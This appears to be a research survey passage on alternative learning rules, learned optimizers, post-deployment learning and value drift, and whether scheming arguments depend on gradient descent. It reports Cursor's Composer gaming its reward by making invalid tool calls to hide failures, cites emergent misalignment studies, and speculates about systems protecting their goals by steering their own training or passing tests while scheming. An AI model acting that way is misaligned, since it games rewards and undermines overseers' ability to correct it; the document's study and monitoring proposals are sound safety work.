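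Unusual activation functions, such as a bell curve that gives the same output for x and −x, made symmetry easy to find. The copies had the same functions, so these alone can't explain the difference, but they may have helped evolution more than gradient descent.

Finally, each network drew only one picture. The loss did not reward using one mechanism for both halves of the skull, since two separate mechanisms could fit the pixels equally well. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training one network on many skulls might produce a shared mechanism, but they did not test this. Their evidence also comes mostly from looking at neurons in networks that drew just three pictures.

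Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce the same disorder as backpropagation when they optimize a fixed objective. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder pictures, without human selection. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks, which hints at the same disorder. Evolution strategies also optimize a fixed score, so there is no reason to expect them to produce networks as tidily organized as Picbreeder's.

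### Searching for activities instead of weights

Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, used evolution with a fixed objective in a different way. They searched for good activities, which involve far fewer numbers than the weights do:

1. Run an image through an untrained network with added noise to get many candidate activities for its first block of layers.
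2. Keep the candidates that lead to the best classification, then average pairs of them and add noise to make new ones.
3. Fix the best result and repeat for the next block.
4. Train a deeper network by gradient descent to produce these activities from the images.

The classification loss never sends gradients into the convolutional layers, but accuracy approached that of SGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Vegesna and Dahal report that the networks' activities developed differently during training. The search handles each image separately, so it doesn't directly reward using the same feature for similar images. Vegesna and Dahal had to smooth the candidate activities across neighbouring image positions to make them learnable.

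### What interpretability tools could assume

Some interpretability tools should work whatever rule trained the network. Researchers can switch off a neuron and rerun the network, which takes only forward passes. They can also train a linear classifier on a layer's activities to check what information the layer holds, though this doesn't show that the network uses that information. Tools that trace an output back through the layers with gradients need a network with usable gradients, even if training didn't use them. They would work on a forward-forward network with ReLU neurons, but not directly on the integer language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained with evolution strategies.

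Sparse autoencoders break a layer's activities down into a larger number of features, each rarely active, which assumes that the layer uses superposition. This assumption is reasonable when the data have many sparse features and the learning rule minimizes an ordinary task loss. It is less safe for Hebbian layers, which can merge features beyond recovery. In forward-forward networks, an interpretability tool also has to treat the overall strength of a layer's activity separately from its pattern, because the strength determines the layer's goodness but only the pattern reaches the next layer.

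Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning would be less informative if the model were fine-tuned with evolution strategies, because most of the weight change is a random walk. Comparing activations on the same inputs should work better.

Under any learning rule, including backpropagation, finding one mechanism for a concept doesn't rule out others. A fractured network could use a second mechanism on other inputs, so switching off the first would not reliably remove the behaviour. A network that is hard to read may still have good features. Sheppard and colleagues point out that researchers can't yet tell a jumble of special cases from good features that are unfamiliar to people.

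A first test for any new learning rule would be to train Elhage and colleagues' toy network with it, which would take little compute. Researchers know the network's true features, so they could count how many it stores, see which ones share neurons, and check whether these results change with the random seed.

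## Learned optimizers and discovered learning rules

People designed the update rules for backpropagation, random feedback and evolution strategies. A computer can also search for an update rule, and the resulting learned optimizer may train networks effectively before anyone knows which solutions it tends to produce.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

The search uses two loops. The inner loop trains a network with a rule that has adjustable numbers of its own. The outer loop changes those numbers so that later networks train better. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, write one step of the inner loop as

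φ ← φ − U(g, …; θ)

where φ stands for the network's weights, g for the gradient, U for the rule and θ for the rule's adjustable numbers. In SGD, θ is just the learning rate, and U multiplies it by g. In a learned optimizer, θ can be all the weights of a second neural network.

The outer loop scores each θ, usually by the training loss, either averaged over the run or measured after a fixed number of steps. It ranks two rules with the same score equally, even if they produce networks that behave differently.

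Learning rules with the same score can produce models that make different predictions on new inputs. Suppose the model is y = a·p + b·q, with a and b starting at zero, and the only training example is p = q = 1 with target 2. The rule has one learning rate for a and another for b, and its score is the loss after a single step. The slopes of the loss with respect to a and b are both −2, so the step sets a and b to twice their learning rates. The loss is then zero whenever the two rates add up to 1. For the new input p = 1, q = 0, the trained model predicts 1 if the rates are 0.5 and 0.5, but 2 if they are 1 and 0.

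The rule that the search returns depends on the outer loop's implicit bias. Gradient descent on the two rates ends at (0.5, 0.5) when it starts from (0, 0), but at (0.75, 0.25) when it starts from (0.5, 0), in which case the model predicts 1.5. Testing the rules on held-out data would distinguish between them only if the data included inputs where p and q differ.

### VeLO, an optimizer made of neural networks

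For each weight matrix, VeLO runs a network with memory that receives statistics of the weights and gradients, the training loss, and the fraction of the run completed. This network generates a tiny network that calculates the change in each weight. The outer loop scored each run only by its final training loss. It used evolution strategies, which average over many small changes to the rule, because one such change can completely alter a long run. The search took about 4,000 chip-months of computing, spread over thousands of TPUs, Google's AI chips.

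On each of 83 small tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half it was more than four times as fast. It did worse on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. It also struggled to continue training a network that another optimizer had partly trained, a case that never came up in the outer loop, where networks always started from random weights.

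The score's omissions caused other side effects. It counted only the final loss, so the loss could level off or even rise during part of a run. In a language model with 100 million weights, activations grew without limit and caused many runs to fail. A very small weight decay fixed this. Metz and colleagues think the growth occurred because the model was much larger than those used in the search.

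Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks against five standard optimizers with default settings. On a scale of training speed where 1 means fastest on every task, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. VeLO also has a setting that needs tuning, the number of training steps, which users must enter in advance. When the researchers entered the full number, VeLO reached the training target on molecules but not on ad clicks. When they entered 75% of it, the reverse happened.

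VeLO did better on held-out data, with a speed score of 0.71 compared with 0.24 for Adam. On ImageNet, its training loss was more than twice Adam's, but its validation loss was lower than any other optimizer's. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO overfitted less because it fitted the training data less well. If so, we can learn little from this result about which solutions VeLO tends to find among those that fit the training data equally well.

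The sizes of VeLO's steps are a clear sign that it tends toward different solutions than SGD does. Metz and colleagues found that they could differ by up to six orders of magnitude, both between tasks and between weight matrices in one network. Uneven steps change the balance between layers. In the two-weight network, training ends near (0.93, 2.15) if both weights have the same learning rate, near (1, 2) if the second weight hardly moves, and near (0.5, 4) if the first hardly moves.

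### Lion, a short program found by search

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a rule in the form of a program:

1. Start with 1,000 copies of AdamW, written as a short list of mathematical statements.
2. Pick two programs at random and copy the one with the better score.
3. Insert, delete or change one statement in the copy, add it to the population and remove the oldest program.
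4. Repeat, then test the best programs on larger tasks to weed out those that only suit the small ones.

The score was performance on held-out data, so this outer loop did measure generalization, at least on data like the training data. The researchers then removed statements that made no difference, including an arcsine, and simplified the rest. The result, Lion, keeps a running average m of past gradients and updates each weight w as follows:

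update = sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g)

w ← w − η·(update + λ·w)

m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g

The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from the weight decay λ·w, every weight moves the same distance at each step, regardless of the size of its gradient. Moving each weight by η against the sign of its gradient reduces the loss fastest among all steps in which no weight moves further than η. Gradient descent takes the step that reduces the loss fastest among those of equal straight-line length.

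The choice of update rule can change what a network predicts. Suppose the model y = a·p + b·q starts with both weights at zero and learns from the single example p = 2, q = 1 with target 2. Gradient descent raises a twice as fast as b and ends at (0.8, 0.4), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Small steps that use only the sign of each gradient, without momentum or weight decay, raise both weights equally and end at (0.67, 0.67), the exact fit whose largest weight is smallest. For p = 1, q = 0, the first model predicts 0.8 and the second predicts 0.67.

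Weight decay also has a different effect in Lion. If a weight is larger than 1/λ in size, decay outweighs the sign term and the weight shrinks. With λ = 0.5, for example, no weight can stay outside the range from −2 to 2. Chen, Liu and colleagues show in *Lion Secretly Solves a Constrained Optimization* that Lion minimizes the loss subject to this limit on every weight. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion approaches a solution of this constrained problem at the same rate as SGD, counted in steps. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) gives a similar analysis of Muon, in which the limit applies to how much a weight matrix can stretch its input.

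The measured differences in generalization are modest. A vision Transformer trained on ImageNet with Lion had a higher training error than one trained with AdamW, but also a higher test accuracy (77.4% compared with 75.5%). "Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms", the paper that introduced Lion, suggests that the sign operation causes this by acting like noise, and reports that training with Lion ends in smoother regions of the loss.

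They also trained language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, some with Lion and others with Adafactor, a relative of Adam. The two gave the same perplexity throughout training. When the models saw one worked example per task, those trained with Lion scored 0.6 to 1.0 points higher on text generation and 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on language understanding. Random seeds alone can shift benchmark averages by about half a point, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, though Lion was ahead in all six comparisons.

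### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

VeLO and Lion change how a network minimizes a loss that people chose. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) uses the outer loop to discover the loss as well. The inner loop trains agents, which are networks that choose actions in a game or simulation. A second network, the meta-network, uses an agent's rewards and predictions to define the loss that the agent minimizes.

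The agents also make extra predictions, and the meta-network, rather than the designers, determines what these predictions come to represent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people decide what an agent should predict, such as the total reward that will follow an action.

The outer loop trains many agents in different environments, measures their performance and uses a gradient to adjust the meta-network. One rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games and then trained agents in other environments without changes. A second rule, Disco103, came from a wider set of environments. The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including some with very different observations and actions. The rules improved when the environments used to discover them were more varied. Some of the extra predictions anticipated large rewards or how random the agent's future choices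 would be.

The agent's network still learns from a loss, so this rule mainly changes the objective. The outer loop rewards good performance in the training environments but doesn't require the discovered loss to make sense to people. Two meta-networks could produce equally high scores with different losses, and their agents might act differently in situations outside those environments.

### Searching for local rules

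The same two loops can search for rules of synaptic plasticity, the process by which connections between neurons change strength. A simple version starts from a formula with adjustable coefficients, such as

Δw = c₁·pre·post + c₂·post²·w

With the learning rate left out, setting c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0 gives the plain Hebbian rule, and changing c₂ to −1 gives Oja's rule. An outer loop can tune the coefficients for a task. According to *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Perin, Anselmi and Deny, 2026), most earlier work on discovering local rules instead used a small neural network to calculate each weight change. Such a network is flexible but doesn't give a readable equation.

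Perin and colleagues search for a polynomial instead:

1. For each layer, list the quantities it may use: its inputs, weights and outputs, and in some experiments those of the next layer or two.
2. Multiply up to four of these together in every way that gives a single number, such as the squared length of the output.
3. Give each product a coefficient and add them up to form the layer's own loss.
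4. Train a network by letting each layer follow the gradient of its own loss, then measure the ordinary loss of the whole network.
5. Use backpropagation through the whole training run to adjust the coefficients, and repeat with new starting weights.

The finished rule doesn't need a full backward pass, but finding it took backpropagation through as many as 500 training steps.

In the main test, a three-layer network with about 800 weights classified digits from a single row of pixels. Each layer could use quantities from itself and the next layer. The outer loop found the rule on the digits 0 to 4, and the researchers tested it by training new networks on 5 to 9:

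| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation in all layers | 71% |
| First layer fixed to principal components, backpropagation in the rest | 68% |
| Discovered local rule | 67% |
| First layer fixed at random weights, backpropagation in the rest | 63% |

A first layer trained with the discovered rule does better than a random one, so the training is useful. But the principal components did slightly better than the discovered rule, and a hand-written Hebbian rule would find them without any search.

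The equations partly explain how the rule works. The last layer's loss combines the ordinary classification loss with a term that raises the score of the correct class. The first layer has no access to the labels. Its loss includes terms that encourage strong outputs, terms that restrain them, and a term that depends on the second layer's response. Perin and colleagues suggest that this last term partly replaces the backward error signal.

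When every layer could use quantities from the whole network, the search could have recovered backpropagation, because the available terms included the ordinary classification loss. Instead, it found a rule that did worse than the more local one, so the outer loop doesn't reliably find the best rule available. The method is also sensitive to its settings, and the classification rule worked less well on a network with a wider first layer.

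### What learned optimizers do inside

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) studied small neural-network optimizers whose only input was the gradient. They froze an optimizer's memory at one moment, fed it a range of gradients and plotted the change it would make to a weight. The slope of this curve is the effective learning rate. A vertical shift indicates momentum, and a curve that flattens at both ends limits the effect of large gradients.

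The optimizers learned to use momentum, limit large gradients, schedule the learning rate, and lower it in a new way when gradients are large. One optimizer, trained to classify digits, also used higher rates for weights in later layers. Most of these mechanisms resemble ones that people had already designed. But the largest network the optimizers trained had only 82,250 weights, and the researchers say they don't yet fully understand how the mechanisms work together. They also didn't test which solution each optimizer tends to reach when several fit the data.

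Researchers can deliberately bias a learned optimizer toward certain kinds of solutions. *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a penalty for sharp minima to the outer loop's score. The learned rule never receives the curvature as an input, so it has to learn steps that tend to end in flat regions. Test accuracy on new small image networks rose by up to 31 points. But the penalty also made the optimizers better at reducing the training loss, so flatness may not explain the whole gain. Metz and colleagues cite other work that trained optimizers for robustness.

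### Do results about SGD still apply?

One could argue that an unanalyzed rule voids every guarantee derived for SGD. Proofs about balanced layers, wide margins and the implicit penalty on large gradients all depend on the exact form of the update. One could also argue that most learned rules still use gradients from backpropagation, so adopting one is no more drastic than switching from SGD to Adam. How well each argument fits depends on the rule:

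| Rule | Uses ordinary backpropagated gradients? | What it changes | Results about SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Yes | Direction of the step | Researchers have derived replacements for some |
| VeLO | Yes, along with other inputs | Direction and size of the step | Unknown, since the rule has no simple formula |
| Disco57 and Disco103 | Yes, for a discovered loss | Objective | Results that rely on a known, fixed loss don't apply |
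| Polynomial local rules | No, each layer follows its own loss | Objective, separately for each layer | Don't apply to the network as a whole |

The case for a small change is strongest for Lion, whose three lines can be analyzed like any hand-written rule, and it also applies to the simple optimizers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analyzed. VeLO is harder to classify because it uses gradients but also receives the weights themselves and the time left in the run, so it could keep changing weights where the gradient is zero. Discovered losses and local rules give the strongest reason to start the analysis again.

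Even learned rules that use ordinary gradients may lead networks to learn different features, since SGD and Adam can already do so on the same data. None of these experiments measured whether learned rules make networks more sensitive to the random seed, change how features share neurons, or favour different behaviour on inputs where solutions that fit the training data disagree. VeLO and Disco103 are public, so researchers could test both without repeating the compute-intensive search.

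## Learning that continues after deployment and the stability of values

The learned optimizers described above, like most training rules, stop changing the network before anyone uses it. Developers train a model, fix its weights, test it and release it, so people use the same model that testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that current safety testing and regulation rely on this.

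Local rules could let a network keep learning after deployment with little extra computation. A Hebbian connection, for example, can update from activities that the forward pass has already computed, with no loss or backward pass. A phone or a robot could therefore update its network with every input, and the network's behaviour could move away from what was seen in testing. Its values, here meaning its lasting tendencies to pursue some things and refuse others, could change too.

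### Fast weights and test-time training

Fast weights change while a network is in use, alongside slow weights that change only in training. In early versions, every connection was equally changeable. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, instead used backpropagation to learn how changeable each connection should be:

effective weight = w + α·H

H ← η · pre · post + (1 − η) · H

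H is the Hebbian trace, a running average of the two neurons' joint activity. It starts each episode of use at zero. Gradient descent sets w, α and η between episodes, and they stay fixed during use. With η = 0.01, the trace halves after about 69 steps without activity. Miconi and colleagues also tested Oja's rule, which lets a trace last indefinitely while the neurons are silent.

One network received five patterns of 1,000 elements each and then had to complete one with half its elements missing. After about 200 training episodes, it got fewer than 1% of the elements wrong. *Backpropamine* (2020) lets a network control the strength of its own plasticity and keeps each trace between −1 and 1 to prevent runaway growth.

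Test-time training layers also learn during use, but from a small loss of their own. A simple version stores a matrix M, which learns to return a list of numbers v when it receives another list, k. Both come from the current token. One gradient step on half the squared error is

M ← M + η(v − Mk)kᵀ

If M is a single number that starts at 0, with k = 1, v = 2 and η = 0.5, the first update changes M to 1 and the second changes it to 1.5. Each update is proportional to the error, v − Mk, times the incoming activity, k, so it is local to the layer. If the layer instead maximizes the product of v and Mk, the update becomes ηvkᵀ, which is Hebb's rule with v as the receiving activity. What the layer has learned disappears with the context, and any drift in values would disappear too. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classes test-time training as a form of in-context learning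 because the learning does not outlast the context.

### Nested Learning

Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, want some of this learning to last. They describe a Transformer as a system with two extreme speeds: attention responds to every token, while the feedforward layers, which store knowledge from pretraining, never change during use. They replace each feedforward layer with a chain of blocks:

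1. Every block processes every token and passes its output to the next block.
2. Each block adds up its gradients over a chunk of tokens, which might be 16 for a fast block and 4,096 for a slow one.
3. At the end of its chunk, the block changes its weights and starts a new sum.

Their Hope model combines these blocks with a module that generates its own learning targets. Networks with Hope's design were more accurate than other continual learning methods on three text classification tests that kept adding new classes. Behrouz and colleagues argue that slow blocks preserve knowledge that fast ones overwrite, and can help the fast ones recover it.

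A slow update schedule doesn't by itself limit drift. If the gradients keep pointing the same way and the learning rates are equal, a block that applies 4,096 gradients at once ends up about as far from its starting weights as one that applies them in groups of 16. The slow block stays closer only if its learning rate is lower or its gradients partly cancel out.

### Continual learning in large models in 2026

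Memory features are already widely used, but changing a model's weights after release is mostly still a research topic, according to *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Hernández-Orallo and others. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) say that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing the model's context. That approach has a safety advantage because a developer can read and delete a harmful note but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

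The coding company Cursor comes closest to having a model learn while people use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects users' reactions to its Composer model, trains the model on them by reinforcement learning, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version's weights stay fixed during use, so Cursor still runs a set of tests before each release, but it has only hours to do so.

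In September 2026, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, said on Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* that models trained to imitate examples lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. This account of his remarks comes from Zhang's summary in Chinese, *我们距离RSI还有多远*.

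### Evidence on stability from gradient updates

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish a new pair of ImageNet classes. In an earlier version of the paper, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The networks had lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things. The researchers prevented this with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used neurons to random weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, one of the researchers, goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method.

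Loss of plasticity would preserve a system's values, but also its mistakes. Continual backpropagation remedies this loss by resetting neurons that score low on a measure of usefulness. That measure depends partly on how active a neuron has been, so the algorithm could reset a neuron that matters only for rare, dangerous requests.

In other studies, further training weakened models' values. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues and by He and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. It also notes that most methods for preventing forgetting aim to preserve task performance, not safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found the same weakening in models trained on data they had generated, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

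Narrow training can also change behaviour broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without saying so. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in a model with only half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI largely reversed the effect by training on a few hundred harmless examples.

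All these results come from gradient updates. They show that a network's values can be fragile, but not how fast or in what direction a local rule would change them.

### A Hebbian rule acting on a trained value

The neuron from the Hebbian example, whose inputs p and q have an average product of 0.6, shows one way it could happen. Suppose training has given the neuron weights of 0.71 and −0.70, so it responds to the difference between p and q. A fixed rule later in the network makes the network refuse a request whenever the neuron's output exceeds 1. A dangerous request has p = 1 and q = −1, and a harmless one has p = q = 1.

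If Oja's rule stays on during use with η = 0.001, the outputs change as follows on average:

| Updates in use | Output for the dangerous request | Output for the harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 1.41 | 0.15 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| 6,000 | 0.11 | 1.41 |

The network ends up refusing the harmless request and accepting the dangerous one. Nobody attacked it, and the data didn't change. As before, Oja's rule moves the weights towards p + q, and the formula has no term that pulls them back towards their trained values. Testing only the dangerous request after 2,000 updates would not have revealed a problem.

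If the product of p and q averaged −0.6 instead, the inputs would vary most along p − q, and the same rule would keep the trained weights in place. Hebbian learning can therefore stabilize a value, but only if that value happens to match the statistics of the inputs.

Values that matter only in rare situations are especially vulnerable to being weakened by continued learning. Under Oja's rule, a connection weakens whenever the receiving neuron is active and the sending one is silent. If other inputs hold the receiving neuron's activity at 1, the connection falls to 37% of its strength after 1,000 such updates at a learning rate of 0.001.

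### What limits the drift

Bounding the trace limits how far learning can move the weights. Suppose the neuron keeps its trained weights as the fixed part w and adds a trace between −1 and 1, scaled by α = 0.2, so each effective weight can move by at most 0.2. The output for the dangerous request then stays above 1 and the output for the harmless one stays below 0.42, so the refusals remain correct. This guarantee weakens as the number of inputs grows. With 1,000 inputs of size 1, shifts of 0.2 per weight can change the sum by up to 200.

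If traces decay over time, the effects of a brief disturbance fade, but those of a lasting one persist because similar inputs keep renewing the traces. Clearing the traces at the end of each session limits drift more reliably, but also erases anything useful the system learned.

Freezing some weights protects only what those weights encode. In the example, the refusal rule failed even though it never changed, because the signal it relied on came to mean something else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating stable parts that handle safety from parts that learn. For this to work, the stable parts would also have to include the features that detect danger, or receive their inputs from features that can't drift.

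Ordinary gradient descent on new data has no term for old values either, but developers can add one. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes continual alignment as minimizing a loss of roughly this form:

loss on current preferences + λ · (departure from earlier aligned versions)

A local rule can include a simpler anchor, in which each connection stores its trained weight w₀ and adds −κ(w − w₀) to every update. This is much like the weight decay that reduced forgetting under evolution strategies. If the Hebbian part pushes a weight by 0.001 per update and κ is 0.01, the weight settles 0.1 away from w₀. The anchor pulls every weight back with the same strength κ, however much that weight affects behaviour, whereas the loss above can penalize changes in behaviour directly.

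### Other local rules

Rules that use an error or a reward depend on who or what supplies it:

- Three-factor rules could strengthen whatever earns approval. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from users' satisfaction. Most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually refuses less, including when the request is dangerous.
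- Predictive coding could learn during use by predicting the next input. It would then keep a value only if the value helped with prediction, or if someone supplied targets that included it.
- Forward-forward learning could reinforce a system's current values, good or bad, if the system treated its own past behaviour as real data.
- Random feedback would let developers add a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour, but the penalty might protect the earlier layers less well, because they would get a distorted version of its error signal.

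These predictions follow from the update formulas. How much they matter in a large network is an empirical question.

### Whether a system could correct or protect its values

Continued learning can also repair values. Developers rarely foresee every situation, and a system that learns in use could learn from its first mistake instead of repeating it until the next release. A few hundred examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment, which suggests that some corrections need little data. But someone has to notice a problem to correct it, whereas values can erode without anyone's involvement. A system that is easy to correct may also be easy to corrupt, because both depend on the same plasticity.

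A system that learns in use also influences its own training, because its actions help determine what data it gets. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its coding model, Composer, made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training. At another point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

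Ordinary reward-seeking explains both cases, and neither shows a model protecting its values. But a system that understood how it learned, and cared about keeping its present goals, could protect them in the same way, by avoiding situations that would change it or seeking out ones that strengthened its current behaviour. Under a Hebbian rule, it wouldn't need to influence a reward, because repeating an activity can be enough to reinforce it. A network that controls its own plasticity, as in *Backpropamine*, would have a more direct way to do this.

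There are also reasons to doubt that this would happen. A system might have no preference about its future values, or might want people to correct them. A simple local rule doesn't give a system such a preference, so it would have to come from earlier training or from what the system learned in use. The system might also be unable to predict how an action would change millions of connections.

### Monitoring that would detect drift

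The most direct check is to give the system the same test questions at regular intervals and compare its answers with those of the released version. The tests should run on a copy that is deleted afterwards, because otherwise the system learns from the tests and may learn to pass them instead of staying safe. The questions should include rare dangerous requests and harmless requests that resemble them. In the example above, the harmless request gave the earlier warning.

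Measuring the distance between weights takes less compute than measuring change in behaviour, but it is a poor substitute. A large random change to the weights can leave behaviour almost unchanged, as the evolution strategies results showed, while a small change in some directions can alter it a great deal. A limit on drift would therefore be more useful if it applied to the system's outputs on a fixed set of inputs and triggered automatic retesting when exceeded.

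Monitoring the inside of the network could reveal problems that no test question triggers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes checking after each batch of updates whether the features behind refusals still exist, but acknowledges that the tools for this aren't ready. In the toy network, the check would have to confirm both that the refusal rule was intact and that the neuron feeding it still responded to danger.

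Regular tests find drift only after it has happened. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* proposes running a system through many possible histories in a sandbox before release, then forecasting how it will change afterward. For systems that use local learning rules, developers could run copies through simulated months of use, including long stretches without dangerous requests. Logs of inputs and updates, and saved versions of the weights, would help them find when a change began and undo it.

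If updates took little enough computation to run on each device, every user's copy would become a different model, which would also make testing harder. If 1% of copies had drifted badly, testers would need to examine about 300 copies chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

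## Which scheming and inner-alignment arguments depend on gradient descent

Continued learning can change the goals a system already has. Other arguments concern how a system first gets its goals, and whether they match the objective its developers trained it on, which researchers call inner alignment. Many researchers worry most about scheming, or deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can keep different goals and pursue them later. A schemer would behave the same way in training as a system with the intended goals, so developers can't use training scores to tell them apart. Predictions about which one will result depend on the implicit bias of training, and they usually assume gradient descent.

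### Goals that fit the training data but differ outside it

Researchers trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to collect a gold coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of the screen. The agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) uses this case to show that a goal can fit all the training data and still be the wrong one. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) had already described the general problem.

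The argument's only assumption about training is that it selects for behaviour. An agent that seeks coins and one that heads right get the same score on every training level, whether training updates the weights using backpropagation, predictive coding, random feedback or evolution strategies (ES).

The learning rule can still affect which goal the agent learns. In the model y = a·p + b·q, let p stand for the coin and q for the right-hand edge, which always appear together in training. Gradient descent starting from a = b = 0 gives them equal weight. With evolution strategies (ES), the balance between the weights drifted, so separate runs would rely on the coin to different degrees.

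Moving the coin in some levels would help under any of these rules, because an agent that only heads right would then score worse. In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, Xu (2020) describes an agent that should pick apples but has learned to take round red things off trees. Developers could add red ornaments and tomatoes to its training. Such examples don't favour honest systems over schemers, though, because a schemer that understands what the developers want would also leave the ornaments alone.

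The argument changes for learning rules with other objectives. Forward-forward learning scores each layer separately, so each layer could learn to rely on the edge instead of the coin. An unsupervised Hebbian layer has no task score, so it learns whatever is common in its inputs, and any match with the developers' goal is a coincidence.

### Counting the goals that lead to scheming

Xu compares three types of system that would all do well in training:

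- One has exactly the goal that the developers intended.
- One has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
- One has some other goal and behaves well for now, because this helps it to reach that goal later.

Few goals belong to the first two types, but almost any long-term goal could belong to the third. Xu concludes that a system picked at random from those that do well would probably be a schemer, and that anyone who expects SGD to produce something else must show that it favours the first two types.

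Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. For example, after the network with seven binary inputs is trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit the data, but only about one in 220 billion of them gets at least 58 of the other 64 inputs right. If training were equally likely to pick any of these functions, a network would almost never do well on new inputs, yet trained networks regularly do when the target is simple.

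The objection defeats an argument that counts every function equally. A better version counts weight settings, because some functions correspond to many more settings than others. That version requires knowing both how many goals are possible and how much of weight space the networks with each goal occupy.

Small differences in description length can reverse the result. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose the chance of reaching a network halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. Suppose also that the one aligned goal takes 12 bits and that 1,000 goals that lead to scheming take 20 bits each. Schemers are then almost four times as likely as aligned systems (1,000 × 2⁻²⁰ compared with 2⁻¹²). If the planning that scheming requires adds another three bits, aligned systems become about twice as likely as schemers.

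The counting argument does not refer to gradients. It requires a prior over functions, which is a probability for each function before training, and assumes that training roughly follows this prior. Guess-and-check matches this assumption best because it draws networks at random and keeps those that fit the data. Gradient descent behaves much like random sampling in some experiments on simplicity but differs from it in others. Replacing gradient descent with evolution strategies would not remove the argument. A rule that scores each layer separately would require a new count, because different networks would do well in training.

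### Simplicity and speed

In his simplicity argument, Hubinger divides a system into a model of the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and a goal. Every capable system needs the first two, so any difference in complexity comes from the goal. An aligned system's goal has to capture everything the developers want, which may be complicated, whereas a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal and work out what the developers want when needed.

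Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), doubts that a simpler goal would save many weights. A schemer also has to understand concepts such as honesty, so its world model contains them. The only saving is in the weights that mark which concept is the goal. If a system had 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), it could label each with 50 bits. With one weight per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 weights in a model that might have a trillion.

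Whether 50 bits matter depends on why training favours simplicity. If it does so because simple goals leave more weights free for other uses, the saving is negligible. But if the chance of reaching a network halves with every extra bit, as in the calculation above, saving 50 bits makes a network about 10¹⁵ times more likely. Carlsmith considers both mechanisms and finds the first more convincing. The experiments that support the second measured the input-output functions of very small networks, which had no goals. Scheming also requires extra reasoning, and describing that reasoning could easily take more than the 50 bits saved.

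If simplicity alone decided the outcome, a schemer's goal could be unrelated to its training. In Carlsmith's example, a system trained on gold coins ends up wanting as much hydrogen as possible because that is the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith finds this outcome implausible because it ignores the path that training takes. The prediction would be the same for any learning rule that has the same simplicity prior.

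A related argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is that training favours systems that search for good actions, because a search procedure is shorter than a list of correct responses. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that a search procedure is short to describe but uses a lot of computation, and a network can do only a fixed amount. For example, one of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order. A network that can perform only a few dozen steps in a row may do better with rules of thumb.

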